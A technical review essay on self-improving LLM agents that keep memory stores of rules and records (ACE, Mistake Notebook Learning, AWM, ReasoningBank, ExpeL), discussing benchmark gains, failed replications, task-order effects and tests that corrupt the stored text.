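Dynamic Cheatsheet's curator rewrites the whole store each time, which can destroy its contents. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran it on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, such as payment, music and file apps, that an agent operates by writing code. After 60 tasks, the store held 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the store to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any store. Zhang and colleagues call this "context collapse".

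Their own system, ACE, divides the work among three roles, which one model can fill:

- The *generator* attempts a task with the store, called the playbook, in its prompt. It also notes which entries helped or misled it.
- The *reflector* reads the attempt and any feedback on it, works out what went wrong and states a lesson. It can refine the lesson up to five times.
- The *curator* compares the lesson with the playbook and writes only what is missing.

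Each entry in the playbook has an identifier, a short text and two counters, for how often it was helpful and how often harmful. An ordinary program adds the new entries and merges near-duplicates. If $P_t$ is the playbook and $\Delta_t$ the curator's additions, then

$$P_{t+1} = \mathrm{Merge}(P_t \cup \Delta_t),$$

so the model never rewrites an old entry by accident while adding a new one. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, this raised the completion rate from 63.7% to 76.2%. When the model rewrote the playbook in full each time, the rate reached only 67.3%.

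In one example from ACE's prompts, an agent has to find how much money a user has sent to roommates since January. It searches payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and "utilities" and gets 79 instead of 1,068. The reflector concludes that the agent should have looked up the roommates in the Phone app's contacts. The curator then adds a rule to always identify people from the contacts, never from payment descriptions.

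### What the reflector is allowed to see

*Agentic Context Engineering* says in its abstract that ACE can work without labelled supervision, but the published prompts are for a version with labels. On AppWorld, the reflector's prompt has spaces for a correct program and for the results of unit tests, which check whether the agent completed the task. The curator's prompts for AppWorld and a financial task both state that the reflection was "generated using ground truth answers". They add that these answers won't be available when the playbook is used, so the curator should write entries that help later predictions match the ground truth.

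Zhang and colleagues also ran ACE without true answers. For AppWorld, they describe the remaining feedback as signals such as whether the code ran successfully, so it is unclear whether the reflector still received the unit test results. They print no separate prompts for these runs. If they used the same prompts, those for the reflector and curator included two human-written examples of good AppWorld rules. This was probably a small advantage, since the prompt for the agent without a playbook also included hints about using the Phone app and reading every page of results.

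### ACE with and without true answers

The two financial tasks are FiNER, in which the model tags each item in company reports with one of 139 accounting categories, and Formula, in which it applies financial concepts and calculates an answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, filled all three roles. In the table, "prepared" means that ACE built the playbook from training tasks and then froze it, and "updated" means that the store changed after every test task.

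| Store | True answers? | AppWorld | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42.4 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| ACE, prepared | Yes | 59.4 | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE, prepared | No | 57.2 | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE, updated | Yes | – | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE, updated | No | 59.5 | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, updated | Yes | – | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, updated | No | 51.9 | 68.3 | 62.5 |

On AppWorld, true answers made little difference. The prepared playbook raised the score by 17.0 points with them and 14.8 without. It also did much better than GEPA, a method that searches for a better prompt, which scored 46.4 even with true answers. In a separate comparison, GEPA used about five times as many tokens in preparation. ACE probably succeeded without true answers because AppWorld gives the agent plenty of other information, including an error message when it calls a function incorrectly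 and the data when it calls one correctly.

The updated playbook that scored 59.5 had first been prepared on training tasks, an advantage Dynamic Cheatsheet didn't have. Without that preparation, ACE scored 56.1, which reduced its lead over Dynamic Cheatsheet from about 8 points to about 4.

FiNER provides no feedback from running code or from a simulated environment. Without true answers, the prepared playbook's gain shrank from 7.6 points to 0.4, while the updated playbook lowered accuracy by 3.4 points and Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered it by 2.4. Zhang and colleagues say that misleading signals can pollute the store in such cases, and that this kind of adaptation "depends critically on feedback quality".

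ACE also had no outside feedback on Formula in these runs, yet it kept most of its gain. Perhaps the model can catch mistakes in a calculation by redoing it, but can't work out from rereading a company report which of two similar categories the official answer uses. Song and colleagues found a similar contrast between arithmetic and trivia. The updated playbook scored 2 points higher on Formula without true answers than with them, which suggests that differences of that size may be due to chance.

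The loss on FiNER did not occur with every model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three others, again without true answers and with the store changing after each question:

| Model | No store | ACE | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7 | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6 | 70.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5 | 63.6 | 59.0 |

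ACE improved the scores of three of the four models by 1.1 to 3.9 points, while Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered all four. A model can therefore improve by using its own unmarked attempts, even on this task. True answers still helped more, and with a prepared playbook, GPT-5.1 reached 81.0% when it had true answers and 78.2% when it didn't.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE's tolerance of bad lessons by telling the reflector to write harmful ones. A harmful lesson at every fifth step lowered FiNER accuracy only from 78.3% to 76.1%. Accuracy fell below the 70.7% of the model without a playbook only when every lesson was harmful. These results suggest that ACE can tolerate occasional mistakes, but the other lessons in these runs came from true answers, which could expose a bad entry. A model that has no true answers and misunderstands a category is likely to write the same bad lesson repeatedly.

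### Another team's results

In *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, Ye, He and colleagues (2026) tested ACE on five kinds of task, supplying correct answers where they could. Their results for ACE were mostly good, although they were promoting a rival method. With DeepSeek-V3.1, a prepared playbook raised accuracy from 58% to 71% on their version of FiNER and from 63.7% to 79.2% on diagnosing diseases from symptom descriptions.

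On the diagnosis task, though, putting labelled examples in the prompt did better, at 84.4%. A playbook that ACE updated during the test scored 62.3%, slightly worse than no playbook. Ye and colleagues suggest that reflecting on the examples adds noise when new cases closely resemble them. On FiNER, ACE's playbook grew from 12,000 tokens after one pass through the training data to 79,000 at the end, but accuracy fell slightly, from 71% to 70%.

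### Comparing five attempts at the same problem

The reflector in ACE studies one attempt at a time. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, have the model compare several attempts at the same problem. They adapted the idea from GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models, which gives each attempt $i$ in a group a score

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},$$

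where $r_i$ is its reward. If two of five attempts are right, each right one scores 1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. GRPO then changes the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely. In the training-free version, the model summarises the five attempts, explains why some succeeded and others failed, and writes a short lesson. It then adds, changes or deletes rules in the store.

DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus went through 100 practice problems three times in this way. It then attempted AIME problems using a tool for running code. The scores are averages over 32 runs.

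| Rules in the prompt | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| Written without attempting any problems | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| From attempts, without true answers | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| From attempts, with true answers | 82.7 | 73.3 |

In the second row, a useful control that few of these papers include, the model wrote the same number of rules from what it already knew, and they didn't help. Attempting the problems without true answers added about one point, presumably because the model could see which answers its attempts agreed on. One point is less than a third of a problem on a set of 30, though Cai and colleagues call these results "impressive" and take them as evidence that the method can work where true answers are unavailable. With true answers, the gain was about four times as large on the 2024 problems and five times as large on the 2025 problems.

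Comparing attempts also mattered. When the model learned from only one attempt at each problem, it scored 80.4% and 69.3%, hardly better than it did without the correct answers.

The same comparison on a set of web searches gave 66.7% with no rules, 64.7% with rules written in advance, 66.7% with rules from unmarked attempts and 68.6% with true answers. All four scores fit a test of 51 questions. If that was the size, no set of rules changed the score by more than one question, which is very weak evidence about whether the rules help.

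### Keeping a rule only if scores improve

A more cautious system would try out each rule before keeping it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mistake Notebook Learning*, do this with batches of 16 tasks. The model attempts the batch, and a *tuner*, usually the same model in another role, groups the failures by subject and writes notes on how to avoid them. The model then attempts the same batch again with the new notes. If $R$ is the score of an answer, $\hat r_i$ the first answer to task $i$ and $\hat r'_i$ the second, the system computes

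$$\Delta = \#\{i : R(\hat r'_i) > R(\hat r_i)\} - \#\{i : R(\hat r'_i) < R(\hat r_i)\}$$

and keeps the notes only if $\Delta$ is above zero, meaning that more answers improved than got worse.

The source of $R$ matters, and it differs by task. In mathematics and in writing database queries, the system compares each answer with the true one. In the agent tasks, from AppWorld and Mind2Web (a set of website tasks), the tuner decides whether the agent succeeded, so by default the same model does the task, writes the notes and judges whether they helped.

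The largest gains came with true answers. On 185 database questions, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rose from 24% to 64%, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, rose from 19% to 28%. With the tuner as judge, the gains were smaller:

| Agent task and model | No notes (%) | With notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3-8B | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen3-8B | 1.35 | 2.02 |
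| Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 15.5 | 18.9 |

The AppWorld test had 56 tasks, so Qwen3-8B's gain is one task. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ended with no notes on AppWorld, so its score could not change. The model's gain on Mind2Web is larger, about 10 tasks out of 300. These tasks differ from the ones with true answers, so the smaller gains can't be attributed to the judge alone.

The safeguard adds little accuracy. When Su and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with and without it, the safeguard added 0.4 to 0.9 points on three benchmarks. Its main benefit was shortening the notes in the prompt, by two-thirds on Mind2Web.

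Even with true answers, passing this test doesn't show that a note is general. The prompts in the 2025 version of *Mistake Notebook Learning* require each note to include the original questions with their correct answers, so on its second attempt the model may find the answer to the question it is working on in a note. When Su and colleagues went through the database training questions twice, accuracy on them rose to 62.1%, but accuracy on the test questions fell from 28.1% to 23.2%. They now go through the training questions only once. A batch the tuner had not seen would be a better test of the notes.

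Su and colleagues also ran ACE, with mixed results. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp from 24% to 54% on the database questions but lowered it from 73.2% to 44.6% on AppWorld, where Zhang and colleagues had reported large gains with an earlier DeepSeek model. The set-up may explain part of the difference, since Su and colleagues used 56 training tasks and a single pass. One of their ACE figures is also inconsistent. The share of correct steps for Qwen3-8B on Mind2Web is 0% in the 2025 version and 4.2% in the final version, but it is still given as 0% in the final version's text.

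### How a false rule can pass the test

Su and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguard can't remove systematic errors by the judge. In the roommate task, for example, suppose the agent takes "money sent to roommates" to mean "payments for household bills". It searches the payment descriptions for "rent" and "utilities", its code runs without an error, and it reports 79. A judge that interprets the task the same way counts the attempt as a success, because the search looks sensible and the answer is clear. The model then stores a plausible lesson: to find payments to roommates, search the descriptions for household bills.

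Suppose a batch of 16 tasks includes four more about roommates. Before the new rule, the agent uses the Phone app's contacts in all four. It gets two right, and its code crashes in the other two. With the rule, it searches the descriptions each time and reports four wrong totals.

| Tasks | Before the rule | With the rule | Judge's verdict | True result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Right total | Wrong total | Success both times | Right, then wrong |
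| 3 and 4 | Code crashes | Wrong total | Failure, then success | Wrong both times |

If the other 12 tasks stay the same, the judge counts two improvements and no losses, so $\Delta = 2$ and the system keeps the rule. With the true totals, $\Delta = -2$ and the system would reject it. In ACE, the rule's "helpful" counter could rise for the same reason, since each later answer that follows the rule adds another apparent success. A majority vote wouldn't help if the model misreads the task in most of its samples.

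Error messages wouldn't expose the mistake, because the code for the false rule runs. In a second example from ACE's prompts, an agent reads a fixed number of pages from a music app and finds only 10 of a user's 23 playlists. That code also runs without an error, and only the unit test reveals that playlists are missing. A judge from another developer might notice the roommate mistake, but only if it reads the task differently.

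A unit test that expects 1,068 would provide an independent check, because someone worked out that number without relying on the model's reading of the task. A user who knows what the roommates received would also provide one. The contact list in the Phone app could serve the same purpose if the system required the agent to compare its result with the list. The agent would then see that its total had left out payments to roommates, which would also point to the correct rule.

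## ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, tested again with repeated runs and shuffled tasks

In the roommate example, a false rule entered the store because the judge misread the task the same way the agent did. Correct verdicts would have kept it out. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) and ReasoningBank, two systems for agents that use websites, allow a broader test of how much correct verdicts help. Both originally used a model to judge each attempt, and their developers reported clear gains. In August 2026, Salesforce researchers reran both systems with the true outcomes, several runs per setting and shuffled tasks, and the gains mostly disappeared.

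The main benchmark is WebArena, which has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a map and other websites. A program checks the agent's final answer or the final state of the site.

### Procedures from successful attempts

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) has a model turn successful attempts into *workflows*, short procedures for a common part of a task. Each workflow has a description of its goal and a series of steps, and each step includes the state of the page, the agent's reasoning and an action. The model replaces specific details with placeholders, so an order for dry cat food can produce a general procedure for finding a product.

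The store starts with no workflows. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it judges the attempt successful, it writes one or more workflows, which go into the prompt for every later task on the same website. New workflows can build on old ones. On the map site, for example, the agent first stored a procedure for finding a place by name, then extended it to get the place's zip code. Most of the improvement on the map site came within the first 40 tasks.

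With GPT-4, AWM solved 35.5% of WebArena's tasks. The best comparable agent at the time solved 23.5%, but it also read each page's HTML code. When it read only a text outline of the page, as AWM does, it solved 15.0%. Many WebArena tasks share a template, so Wang and colleagues also ran a subset with one task per template to test whether the workflows helped only with near-copies of earlier tasks. AWM scored 33.2% on this subset and the agent reading only the text outline scored 20.5%, so the workflows evidently helped with different tasks too.

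The gain was much smaller with a stronger model. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, found that AWM raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.7% to 36.3%. Their own system, which stores short programs instead of text, reached 40.4%. Its agent repeats the task with each new program and stores the program only if a model judges the result correct and every call to the program changed the web page. New programs passed this check after 15.6% of attempts, whereas AWM added a workflow after 31.4%, so AWM probably stores many workflows that would fail this check.

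### Lessons from failures as well

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, store lessons from failed attempts too. Their loop has four steps:

1. A program finds the most similar earlier task and puts its lessons into the prompt. At each step of the new task, the agent has to state whether it will use each lesson.
2. After the attempt, the same model judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the true answer.
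3. The model writes up to three lessons on why the attempt worked or how to avoid the failure. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content.
4. A program adds the lessons to the store. It never removes any.

In one example, the agent had to find the date of a user's first purchase from a shop. Without a memory store, it looked only at a table of recent orders and gave the wrong date. With a lesson from an earlier task, it opened the full order history and found the right date.

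Ouyang and colleagues compared ReasoningBank with AWM and with Synapse, which stores raw records. They used 684 WebArena tasks and left out the map site, which had technical problems.

| Model | No store (%) | Synapse (%) | AWM (%) | ReasoningBank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

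ReasoningBank's largest gains here were 8.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. AWM added less than a point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and slightly lowered Claude's score. ReasoningBank used only about 4% more tokens per task, partly because the agent finished in fewer steps.

On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. The score fell from 49.7% to 44.4% when the prompt included lessons from four earlier tasks instead of one, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to conflicts and noise.

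The model's verdicts on the shopping tasks were right 72.7% of the time. To test how much the errors mattered, Ouyang and colleagues replaced the model's verdicts with true ones and flipped a set share at random. Scores were similar when 70% to 90% of the verdicts were right, and highest when all of them were. Random flips are a mild test, though, since a real judge may repeat the same mistake.

ReasoningBank also helped on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 54.0% to 57.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 34.2% to 38.8%. Gains of this size are hard to separate from luck in a single run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts on the same benchmark and found that a single run's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model and the program around it. Luck is unlikely to explain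 all of ReasoningBank's gains, because it improved every model on every benchmark, but luck could easily have changed their size.

### Three runs, three benchmarks and a newer model

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) reran both systems on WebArena, VisualWebArena and SCUBA. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images, and SCUBA has 267 usable tasks in customer-management software. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, acted as the agent and wrote the workflows and lessons. They ran each setting three times in full, starting each run with a new store.

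Ye and colleagues gave the rule writer the true outcome of each attempt instead of a model's verdict, which they had found too noisy. This change should have favoured the stores, and it rules out bad self-grades as an explanation for the results.

Without a memory store, GPT-5-mini solved 55.3% of the 684 tasks, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved with ReasoningBank. On all 812 tasks, it solved 54.8%, compared with 36.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AWM. Ye and colleagues also upgraded the program around the model, which accounts for some of the difference.

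| Benchmark and task order | No store (%) | AWM (%) | ReasoningBank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
| WebArena, first shuffle | – | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| WebArena, second shuffle | – | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| VisualWebArena, default | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| VisualWebArena, first shuffle | – | 52.4 | 56.0 |
| VisualWebArena, second shuffle | – | 52.9 | 56.4 |
| SCUBA, default | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

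With tasks in the default order, AWM slightly lowered the score on all three benchmarks. ReasoningBank raised it by 1.5 points on WebArena, with a p-value of 0.23, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 23% of the time if ReasoningBank had no effect. With three more runs, the gain was 1.4 points and the p-value was 0.07. A small real benefit is quite possible, but the measured gain is far below the 7.2 points reported in the original paper.

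On SCUBA, Synapse did best, with 33.2%, so the raw records helped more than either kind of written rule. But Ye and colleagues report Synapse's results only for this benchmark.

When Ye and colleagues shuffled WebArena's tasks, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points became an average loss of 4.5, and AWM lost more than 5. On VisualWebArena, AWM also lost points, but ReasoningBank, with the same model, did slightly better with shuffled tasks than in the default order.

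### A default order that starts with easy tasks

The default order follows the task numbers. Ye and colleagues plotted the success rate of the agent without a store over each stretch of 30 tasks. In two of the three sets they show, the rate began at about 75% and fell below 40% after task 150. They suggest that the benchmarks' writers started with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones.

Starting with easy tasks helps a system that learns from its own attempts, because by the time hard tasks arrive, its store contains procedures that have worked. AWM writes workflows only from successes, so it can fill its store quickly if the first tasks are easy. ReasoningBank can also learn from failures, but the model then has to work out what went wrong, and it may guess incorrectly. In a random order, some hard tasks come early, so more of ReasoningBank's first entries are lessons from failures.

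This explanation fits the WebArena results, but Ye and colleagues did not test it separately, for example with an order that ran from hard to easy. Two websites account for more than four-fifths of the difference between the default order and the first shuffle. ReasoningBank's score fell from 52.8% to 42.4% on the shop and from 59.3% to 45.7% on GitLab, the code-hosting site. The map and forum scores barely changed.

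The comparison uses one baseline for all three task orders, so it also assumes that order doesn't affect an agent without a store. That should hold if each task starts from the same copy of the website. But some WebArena tasks change a site's content, so an imperfect reset could make some orders harder for any agent.

### How early luck compounds

Even with the tasks in their default order, scores varied a good deal between runs of the same system. The best and worst of three GitLab runs were 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank, compared with 4.4 without a memory store. On the map tasks, the gap was 8.3 points with ReasoningBank and 2.8 without a store.

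Let $X_i$ be 1 if the agent solves task $i$ and 0 if it fails. Over $N$ tasks, the variance of its success rate $\bar X$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{N^2}\Big[\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)\Big].$$

Without a store, the attempts don't affect one another, so the second sum is zero and good and bad luck partly cancel out. A store lets the result of one task change the prompt for later ones. If a lucky early success produces a lesson that helps with later tasks, or an unlucky failure produces one that hurts performance on them, the covariances are positive and scores vary more from run to run.

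Even lessons with small effects can make runs vary more. Suppose an entry from the first 20 GitLab tasks has an even chance of raising or lowering the success rate by 3 points on the other 160. That alone would increase the standard deviation between runs from 2.0 points without a store to 3.3, about the same as in ReasoningBank's runs. A store can also make runs more alike if the covariances are negative, for instance when an early failure leads to a useful warning.

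The standard deviation between runs was higher with a store than without one in 17 of 24 cases (two systems on 12 sets of tasks from three benchmarks), lower in 5 and the same in 2. In 11 cases it rose by more than half. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, and each baseline is counted twice because both systems are compared with it. In one part of SCUBA, the numbers of tasks solved in the three runs without a store happened to differ by at most one, which makes both systems look several times more variable there. The result suggests that using a store increases variation, but the exact count is not reliable.

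Three runs can also understate how much results vary. The gap between ReasoningBank's best and worst scores on the shopping tasks grew from 3.2 points with three runs to 8.0 with six. More runs would not have been especially expensive, since one pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini cost about $25.

### Wrong lessons from correct verdicts

Ye and colleagues read a sample of ReasoningBank's lessons to find out why true outcomes hadn't prevented the losses. One recurring problem was advice the agent couldn't follow. Many lessons recommended using an API, which lets programs request data directly, but the agent could only operate a browser, and nobody had told the rule writer about this limit. Other lessons told the agent to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to answer, so the agent could end up waiting until its time ran out.

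When a task was unclear, the model could draw the wrong lesson even from a correct verdict. One WebArena task, set in the shop, reads "I have jaw bruxism problem, show me something that could alleviate the problem." The agent was supposed to open the page for a mouth guard. Instead it gave general medical information without looking at the shop, and the program correctly marked the attempt as a failure. The model then wrote a lesson about asking for a patient's symptoms and history before giving medical guidance, which was useless for shopping. As with Reflexion, the model was told only that it had failed and had to guess why.

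An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from a success. In one map task, it had to check whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The site's route planner didn't work, so the agent took the coordinates from the web address and used the haversine formula to calculate the straight-line distance. It multiplied the result by 1.3 to allow for roads, guessed a speed and answered yes, which was correct. The model stored the method as a reliable fallback, and the agent then used it on other map tasks, where a rough estimate is a poor substitute for the site's own route. This is a direct example of early luck compounding, because the program retrieved the method more often the earlier it entered the store.

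The "true" outcomes were also sometimes wrong. In one task, the agent had to find how much a user had spent on a certain day. It correctly answered $0.00, but the checking program accepted only "0" and marked the answer as a failure. The model then looked for a mistake that didn't exist and produced a lesson to check for other accounts and guest purchases.

### What the repairs recovered

Ye and colleagues tried giving the rule writer three kinds of extra information:

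- the scoring criteria for each task and which of them the agent had met
- error messages from the website, such as a failed attempt to type into a box that was no longer on the page
- instructions to describe how to use the site and to avoid APIs, other websites and requests for confirmation

Each of these changes helped a little on the first shuffled order of WebArena. Together they raised ReasoningBank from 49.8% to 52.7% on that order and added 1.1 points on the second. Both scores remained below the 54.8% that the agent scored without a store. The score in the default order stayed about the same.

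Ye and colleagues calculate that the repairs closed 31% of the loss. They appear to measure the loss from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. If it is measured from the score without a store, the repairs closed about 44%. Either way, more than half of the loss remained, and Ye and colleagues don't know what caused that part.

The repairs also move the system further from learning without labels. The scoring criteria can include the right answer, such as the name of a best-selling product that the agent missed. People wrote the new instructions after reading the faulty lessons on the same benchmarks. It would probably be worthwhile for a company to do this with its own agent, but it amounts to people correcting the store.

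### Other models and another kind of store

Ye and colleagues suggest that the two systems help weaker agents but help strong ones less. Their tests with other models only partly support this. The scores are for all 812 WebArena tasks, again averaged over three runs.

| Model | No store (%) | ReasoningBank, default order (%) | ReasoningBank, first shuffle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6 | 40.5 | 37.0 |
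| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 |

GPT-OSS-120B started at almost the same level as Gemini 2.5 Flash had in the original paper, but it gained nothing, while Flash had gained 8.3 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rose from 46.7% to 53.9% in the original paper, gained only 2.0 points in the retest. The two papers used different sets of tasks and different programs around the model, so this isn't an exact replication. Still, a low starting score evidently doesn't guarantee a gain.

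When the tasks were shuffled, all three models did worse with a store than without one, though the difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro was only a point. The evidence that stores increase variation was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the third model. Across both task orders, the standard deviation rose in 7 of 12 cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would produce.

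The last test used EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of office tasks, and a more flexible form of memory. After learning the true outcome of each task, a model could edit files of instructions and skills. The overall success rate fell from 24.5% to 22.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% for GPT-5.4-mini. These drops are small, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to web browsing or to the fixed formats of AWM and ReasoningBank.

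### Task order in other systems

Task order can also affect which method looks best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compares systems that learn from the same five episodes in three orders. One method ranked first in the original order, another in the reversed order and a third in a mixed order. Each episode has a large influence when there are only five, so the rankings would probably be more stable over a long series of tasks.

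Other results are more favourable to stores. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) tests a system that stores facts and skills, using Qwen3-8B on 600 ALFWorld tasks. The system solved 63.2% of the tasks in their original order and between 57.5% and 63.8% in four shuffled orders. The agent without a store solved 56.2%, about a point below the lowest of these scores. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) uses a store to help predict an agent's next steps and so save time. The store improved predictions in every order on six benchmarks. On ALFWorld, predictions were better when tasks were shuffled than when they were grouped by type (42.4% against 38.0%), perhaps because the store contained more varied examples from the start.

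How much a store helps may depend on how closely new tasks repeat old ones. In *GitOfThoughts* (2026), a store added more than 20 points on near-copies of earlier problems but had no clear effect on new ones. An apparent 15-point gain on 40 problems disappeared in a preregistered repeat test. AWM's success with one task per template shows that a store can sometimes help on tasks that aren't near-copies, at least with an older model.

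Neither original team appears to have replied publicly to the Salesforce results. In April 2026, four months before the re-evaluation, the Google Research article *ReasoningBank* (Yan and Lee, 2026) described its system as "enabling an agent to continuously learn from experience after deployment". Deployed agents receive tasks in whatever order users send them, so the shuffled tests resemble deployment more closely than the default-order tests do. On the shuffled tests, ReasoningBank improved results slightly on VisualWebArena and worsened them on WebArena.

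## Does the agent use the rules it wrote? Tests that corrupt them

Even when a store of rules raises an agent's score, the rules may not be the cause. The prompt is also longer and now includes a statement that the agent has useful experience. One test is to damage the stored text and see whether the agent does worse. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on four systems, 13 models and nine environments. Damaging the raw records usually lowered success, but damaging the rules often made little difference.

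The four systems are ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ReasoningBank and G-Memory. ExpeL was the main test system because it stores records and rules separately and uses both. Dynamic Cheatsheet was tested in the version that also retrieves earlier answers. ReasoningBank stores only rules, and G-Memory keeps one store for several agents that work together.

### How ExpeL fills its store

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, a different team, built an agent that gathers experience on training tasks and then attempts each test task once. It works in four steps:

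1. The agent attempts the training tasks. After a failure it writes a reflection and tries again, as in Reflexion. The environment reports whether each attempt succeeded.
2. GPT-4 reads a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or a group of successes at different tasks. It can then add a rule, edit one, or vote one up or down.
3. Each new rule starts with a count of two. An edit or a vote in favour adds one, a vote against subtracts one, and a program deletes the rule if the count reaches zero.
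4. On a test task, the prompt contains every surviving rule and the most similar successful records.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the agent, both parts of the store helped:

| What the agent had | HotpotQA (%) | ALFWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 28 | 40 |
| Rules only | 36 | 50 |
| Records only | 31 | 55 |
| Rules and records | 39 | 59 |

On WebShop, rules alone gave 37% and records alone 38%.

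The wording of the rules seems to have mattered too. On HotpotQA, the agent's accuracy was 39% with GPT-4's usual rules, 32% with rules that people wrote after studying the agent's mistakes, and 29% when GPT-4 also read the agent's reflections before writing the rules. Zhao, Huang and colleagues suspect that false statements in the reflections misled GPT-4. If any list of rules could have produced the gain, these three scores should have been much closer.

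### Seven kinds of damage

Zhao, Wang and colleagues illustrate their changes with an ExpeL prompt for questions about Wikipedia. In the original record, an agent finds out which of two men died first by searching for each and comparing the dates. One of the original rules is to look up a person's exact name when search results conflict.

| Damage | What happens to the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
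| Records: empty | The heading stays, but the records disappear | "Here are some examples:" with nothing below it |
| Records: shuffled | The steps appear in random order | The verdict "correct" comes first, before either search |
| Records: irrelevant | A record of an unrelated task replaces the original | A question about the birthplace of a singer's father |
| Rules: empty | The heading stays, but the rules disappear | An introduction to past experience, with no experience |
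| Rules: corrupted | Error codes replace some words | The advice to look up a name, with a few words missing |
| Rules: irrelevant | General remarks replace the rules | "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." |
| Rules: filler | Meaningless symbols replace the rules | A row of dollar signs and hashes |

They also removed each section completely, including its heading.

The damage to records and the damage to rules are hard to compare directly. The corrupted rule is still easy to understand, so an agent that follows it properly might do just as well as before. The irrelevant record is not only off-topic but also a bad example of how to solve any question, because its question is about the singer's father, but the agent in it searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes".

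Emptying the records may remove examples of the format the agent should use, as well as the lessons from its earlier attempts. In ExpeL, the retrieved records replace the fixed examples that normally show an agent how to write its thoughts and commands.

### What happened to the scores

With GPT-4o as the agent in ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the records clearly lowered success on most tasks, and emptying them or replacing them with irrelevant ones had a similar effect. Corrupting the rules or replacing them with symbols usually changed the score little, and even removing them completely had only a small effect.

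The clearest figures come from G-Memory on ALFWorld, with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model:

| Text in the store | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Intact | 78.4 |
| Agents' own records emptied | about 71.6 |
| Reference records replaced with irrelevant ones | 47.8 |
| Rules replaced with symbols | 77.6 |

This test has 134 ALFWorld tasks, so the agents solved one fewer task when symbols replaced the rules. The loss of 30.6 points involved reference records that people had prepared in advance, so it shows how much the agents relied on good examples. Emptying the records that the agents had collected themselves lowered the score by 6.8 points, and only this loss is evidence about what they had gained from their own attempts.

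Other evidence that self-generated records help is stronger. In ExpeL, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 59% of ALFWorld tasks with similar records but 42.5% with records chosen at random, so the benefit didn't come only from seeing the right format. Sarukkai and colleagues also reported a large gain on ALFWorld from records without any rules.

Larger models did not use the rules more. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested ExpeL with six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Success rose with size, but at every size, corrupting the records lowered success much more than corrupting the rules did. With the 235-billion-weight model, corrupting ExpeL's rules made almost no difference on HotpotQA and WebShop and slightly lowered success on ALFWorld.

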